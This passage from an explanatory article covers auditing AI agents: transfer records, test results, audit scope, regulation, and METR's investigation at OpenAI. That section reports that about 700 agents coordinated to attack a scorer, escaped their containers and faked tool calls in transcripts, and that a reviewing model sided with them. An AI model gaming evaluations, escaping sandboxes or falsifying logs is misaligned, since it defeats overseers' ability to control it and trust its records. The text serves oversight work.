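| Compaction | A summary replaces older material | An instruction disappears | Limits kept and dropped, with a link to the full text |
| Memory write | The harness saves something for later runs | It saves a false claim | Source, writer and any verification |
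| Consolidation | The harness merges saved memories | A claim loses its source and seems more authoritative | Original entries and their authority |
| Action | The agent changes an outside system | The agent reuses an old approval | Tool, arguments, approval, number of uses and time |
| Rollback | The harness restores an earlier state | Traces of the abandoned steps remain | Which copy of each store it restored |
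| Delegation | One agent hands a task to another | The second agent gets too much authority | Task, permissions passed on and result returned |

Each of the eight records gives the type of transfer, the step, the time, who acted and under what authority. It also identifies what went in and what came out, with labels for source and sensitivity, and lists the checks the harness ran. Each record contains a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so if anyone alters an earlier record, it no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next.

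These records would let the auditor trace the deletion of the March archive backwards. The action record would identify the permission and the text in the agent's context. The compaction record would show whether compaction had preserved the employee's limit. If the third explanation were correct, the source labels would lead back to the supplier's note.

The harness could also prevent the loss. It would save the employee's limits before the agent read any outside text, then have a model check whether each limit was still in the summary. If one was missing, a fixed rule would block the summary or repair it.

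Rollback can also fail when the server that runs a model keeps data from text it has already processed, which it may do to save time. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests on open-weight models in which data from abandoned steps changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the harness had removed those steps from the prompt.

They tested their own design on 240 runs. Of these, 120 were harmless and 120 contained deliberate faults of six kinds, such as dropped instructions, reused approvals and incomplete rollbacks.

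| Records kept | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Standard trace of the agent's run | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Transfer records, fixed checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, fixed and model-based checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The links between inputs and outputs mattered most. Without them, the share of faulty runs in which the system identified the right step fell from 98.3 to 48.3 percent. Fixed checks missed only the runs in which a reworded summary left out a limit but kept every name and number that ordinary code could match. The employee's instruction might disappear this way, so a company would also need the model-based check to catch such cases.

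These results are probably better than a company would get in practice. Shah and Kathrotia chose both the faults and the records meant to reveal them, so the test mainly shows that the records work on the failures they were designed for. The test produced no false alarms in 120 harmless runs, but that is still consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 2.5 percent. Shah and Kathrotia say that live agents still need testing, and that nobody has measured how many real losses the model-based check would catch.

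The basic records take little time and storage. Most took less than 25 millionths of a second to write, and a thousand of them take up about half a megabyte. Model-based checks and storing the full text behind the records take more resources. That text often contains personal data, so the company needs rules on who may read it and how long to keep it. If a session has shaped the agent's lasting memory, the company has to keep the relevant part for as long as the memory exists.

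### Auditing a model, an agent or a whole deployment

An auditor can examine the model, the assembled agent or everything the organisation has deployed. The auditor could find a different cause of the March deletion in each case.

| | Model | Assembled agent | Whole deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor examines | The model's test results and the developer's safeguards | One model and harness with a given set of tools and permissions | All agents, their accounts and owners, the monitoring and the response to alarms |
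| Possible finding in the archive case | The model often ignores limits in long tasks | The harness drops limits when it summarises | Nobody had reviewed the right to delete archives since January |
| Main blind spot | What the harness and tools add | Other agents that share its systems | How a given model will behave on a new task |

Auditors learn little about an agent by testing only its model, because the harness affects the outcome so much. Shah and Kathrotia cite a comparison on a public coding benchmark where switching one model's harness changed its score by more than the gap between the top thirty entries. They recommend reporting results for the model and harness together, along with the tools, summarising method and memory rules used.

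A deployment audit has to include agents that nobody has registered. The auditor can start from the company's accounts and access tokens and identify which ones agents use, because a list from the teams that run the agents would omit any agents they had forgotten. A good audit result shows that the company has sensible controls, but the assembled agent may still have a fault that no one has tested for.

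### How long a result stays valid

An audit result describes the system the auditor examined, so it can become outdated long before its expiry date. If each of the operations agent's 60 tools changes once a year on average, one of them changes about every six days. Assuming the changes are independent, the chance that none of the tools changes within three months is about 3 in 10 million. For the refund agent's 4 tools, the chance is about 37 percent.

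The company can't repeat a full audit every six days, but it can repeat the part of the audit that a change affects. The table lists a suggested minimum, though the right choices depend on how much damage the agent could do.

| Trigger | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version | End-to-end tests of every kind of job |
| New way of summarising, storing memories or retrying | Long runs that check whether limits and approvals survive |
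| New tool or wider permission | The permission review, and tests of the tool together with those it could combine with |
| New source of text that outsiders can write | Prompt injection tests |
| Serious incident, or an alarm nobody can explain | A reconstruction of the run, and a search for similar ones |
| A year without any of these | A check that every permission still has an owner and a use |

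A model provider may update a model without changing its name, and the outside owner of a tool server may change what a tool does. The harness should therefore record exact versions where it can, and the company should run a small set of tests on a schedule even when it has changed nothing itself.

In a sponsored post published by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, QA argues that periodic review is not enough for agents and that other systems should check them continuously, with the power to stop an action. Constant checking would catch changes sooner, but it is a form of monitoring and would have the same false alarms and missed cases, and somebody would still have to audit the checking system.

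### METR's investigation at OpenAI

The Hugging Face break-in led to the most detailed outside investigation of agent behaviour published so far. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the work of two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI in July and August.

OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't use the research model that accounted for about 95 percent of the agents involved, because OpenAI had shut it down. They had to ask for data instead of searching OpenAI's systems themselves.

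METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had requested. The questions covered what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. They did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked, how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR says the report notes every removal that was important to its conclusions.

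The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, whereas The Decoder had reported that they wanted to steal test solutions. The agents had already found a way to generate the answers, but they believed that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating, a check that OpenAI's setup didn't run. Better protection of the answers would therefore not have removed their main reason for attacking.

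Wider access improved the findings. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and at first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied almost 1,200 transcripts from a broader search. METR then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to its author. It concluded that the agents in its data were responsible for well over 95 percent of the board's activity.

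At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 percent, contained tool calls that agents had faked. The agents had broken out of their containers and replaced part of the software that ran their tool calls, so a transcript could show one command while the computer ran another. METR found only small, obvious tests of the technique but could not rule out more convincing fakes. Shah and Kathrotia's records would be vulnerable too, since their design assumes that an attacker cannot modify the harness.

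Three people could not read all of the transcripts, which were often millions of words or word fragments long, so they delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The model sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change under a harmless description, and the model failed to make clear that this was deceptive. METR did not notice the model lying but was not confident that it would have noticed if the model had lied.

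Critics in online discussions of the report called the team too small and the questions too narrow. Some objected to calling the work independent when OpenAI could redact the report and decide whether to invite METR again. Other commenters thought the report was far better than OpenAI's account alone. METR stands by its conclusions, but acknowledges that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators and that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction.

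The terms limit some conclusions more than others. METR based its account of what the agents did on a large, nearly complete set of records, which it partly checked. The report contains very little on whether OpenAI's controls were adequate, because that was outside its scope, so readers should not treat it as an endorsement of them.

### What laws and standards require

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of companies that build the most powerful models, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The governor signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require yearly audits of developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

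The auditor must have relevant expertise, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit but may not make payment depend on the result. The developer must provide all the material the auditor reasonably needs, though it can require the auditor to read it on site without taking notes. The developer then publishes the report with redactions, which it must describe and justify. The law firm Latham & Watkins puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

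These terms give an auditor firmer rights than METR had, but the Act doesn't mention agents' permissions. The audit checks whether a developer has followed the Act's rules, including its own published plan for managing catastrophic risks. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The plan must cover models that get around oversight during internal use, so an auditor might examine permissions if the plan relies on limiting them. The audit requirement doesn't apply to a company that merely uses an operations agent.

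California regulates the auditors instead. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), unchanged as of 9 November, the state must set up a public register of auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may offer or carry out the audits the law covers, and they may not have interests that would impair their independence. An early draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The summary of the enacted law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job while taking part in the audit. At a hearing reported by Citizen Portal, the bill's sponsor said it does not require anyone to have an AI audit.

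A companion law, SB 813, takes effect in January 2027. According to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, it creates a voluntary framework for independent organisations that assess AI models and systems. Summaries of the two California laws cover auditors' competence and independence but don't mention any required review of an agent's permissions.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and a court could not enforce it.

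Private certification comes closest to covering agents' permissions. The AIUC-1 standard for AI agents includes more than 50 safeguards, quarterly testing and annual certification, according to Resilient Cyber, whose author belongs to the consortium behind the standard. An update in early 2026 added controls on agents' identities and permissions. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* explains that companies must also keep logs of an agent's actions and outputs "where permitted". Such a log could still omit the summary that the archive audit needed.

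AIUC, the certifying organisation, also helps a company fix its gaps and then tests the agent, including for unsafe tool calls, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Separate firms audit the company's evidence and procedures, but AIUC accredits them and the company chooses which one to hire. Sensiba, one of these firms, first agrees with its client which product or agent to assess. A certificate for the refund agent would therefore be no evidence about the operations agent, and customers should ask which agent, versions and permissions the certificate covers.

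### In-house and independent auditors

In-house auditors can examine live systems and confidential records without negotiating access. They know which jobs are normal, and they can recheck an agent the day its permissions change. But they work for the company that wants to use the agent, and their managers may not welcome a finding that takes it out of service. Reporting to the board instead of the team that runs the agent reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it.

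Full access doesn't guarantee good judgement either. OpenAI's own staff saw the warnings in June and let the run continue.

Supporters of outside audits often compare them with financial audits. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition told the California hearing that "businesses would not work without audited financial statements." Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce answered that rules for AI auditors were premature because the field lacks objective standards. Her objection is serious, since two competent auditors could examine the operations agent and disagree about whether it passed. But it is a better argument for developing standards than for letting companies judge themselves, and outside audits would help show where the standards need work.

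An outside auditor may also depend on the company's goodwill. Illinois forbids tying an auditor's pay to the audit's result, but the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the next year. METR had no fee at stake and still worried that companies might not invite investigators again.

For the operations agent, the company could have in-house auditors check records and permissions after every change, and bring in an outsider once a year and after any serious incident. The outsider should pick which runs to examine from a complete list. If 1 percent of runs are missing an approval, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them, which can't be assumed of a sample the company picks.
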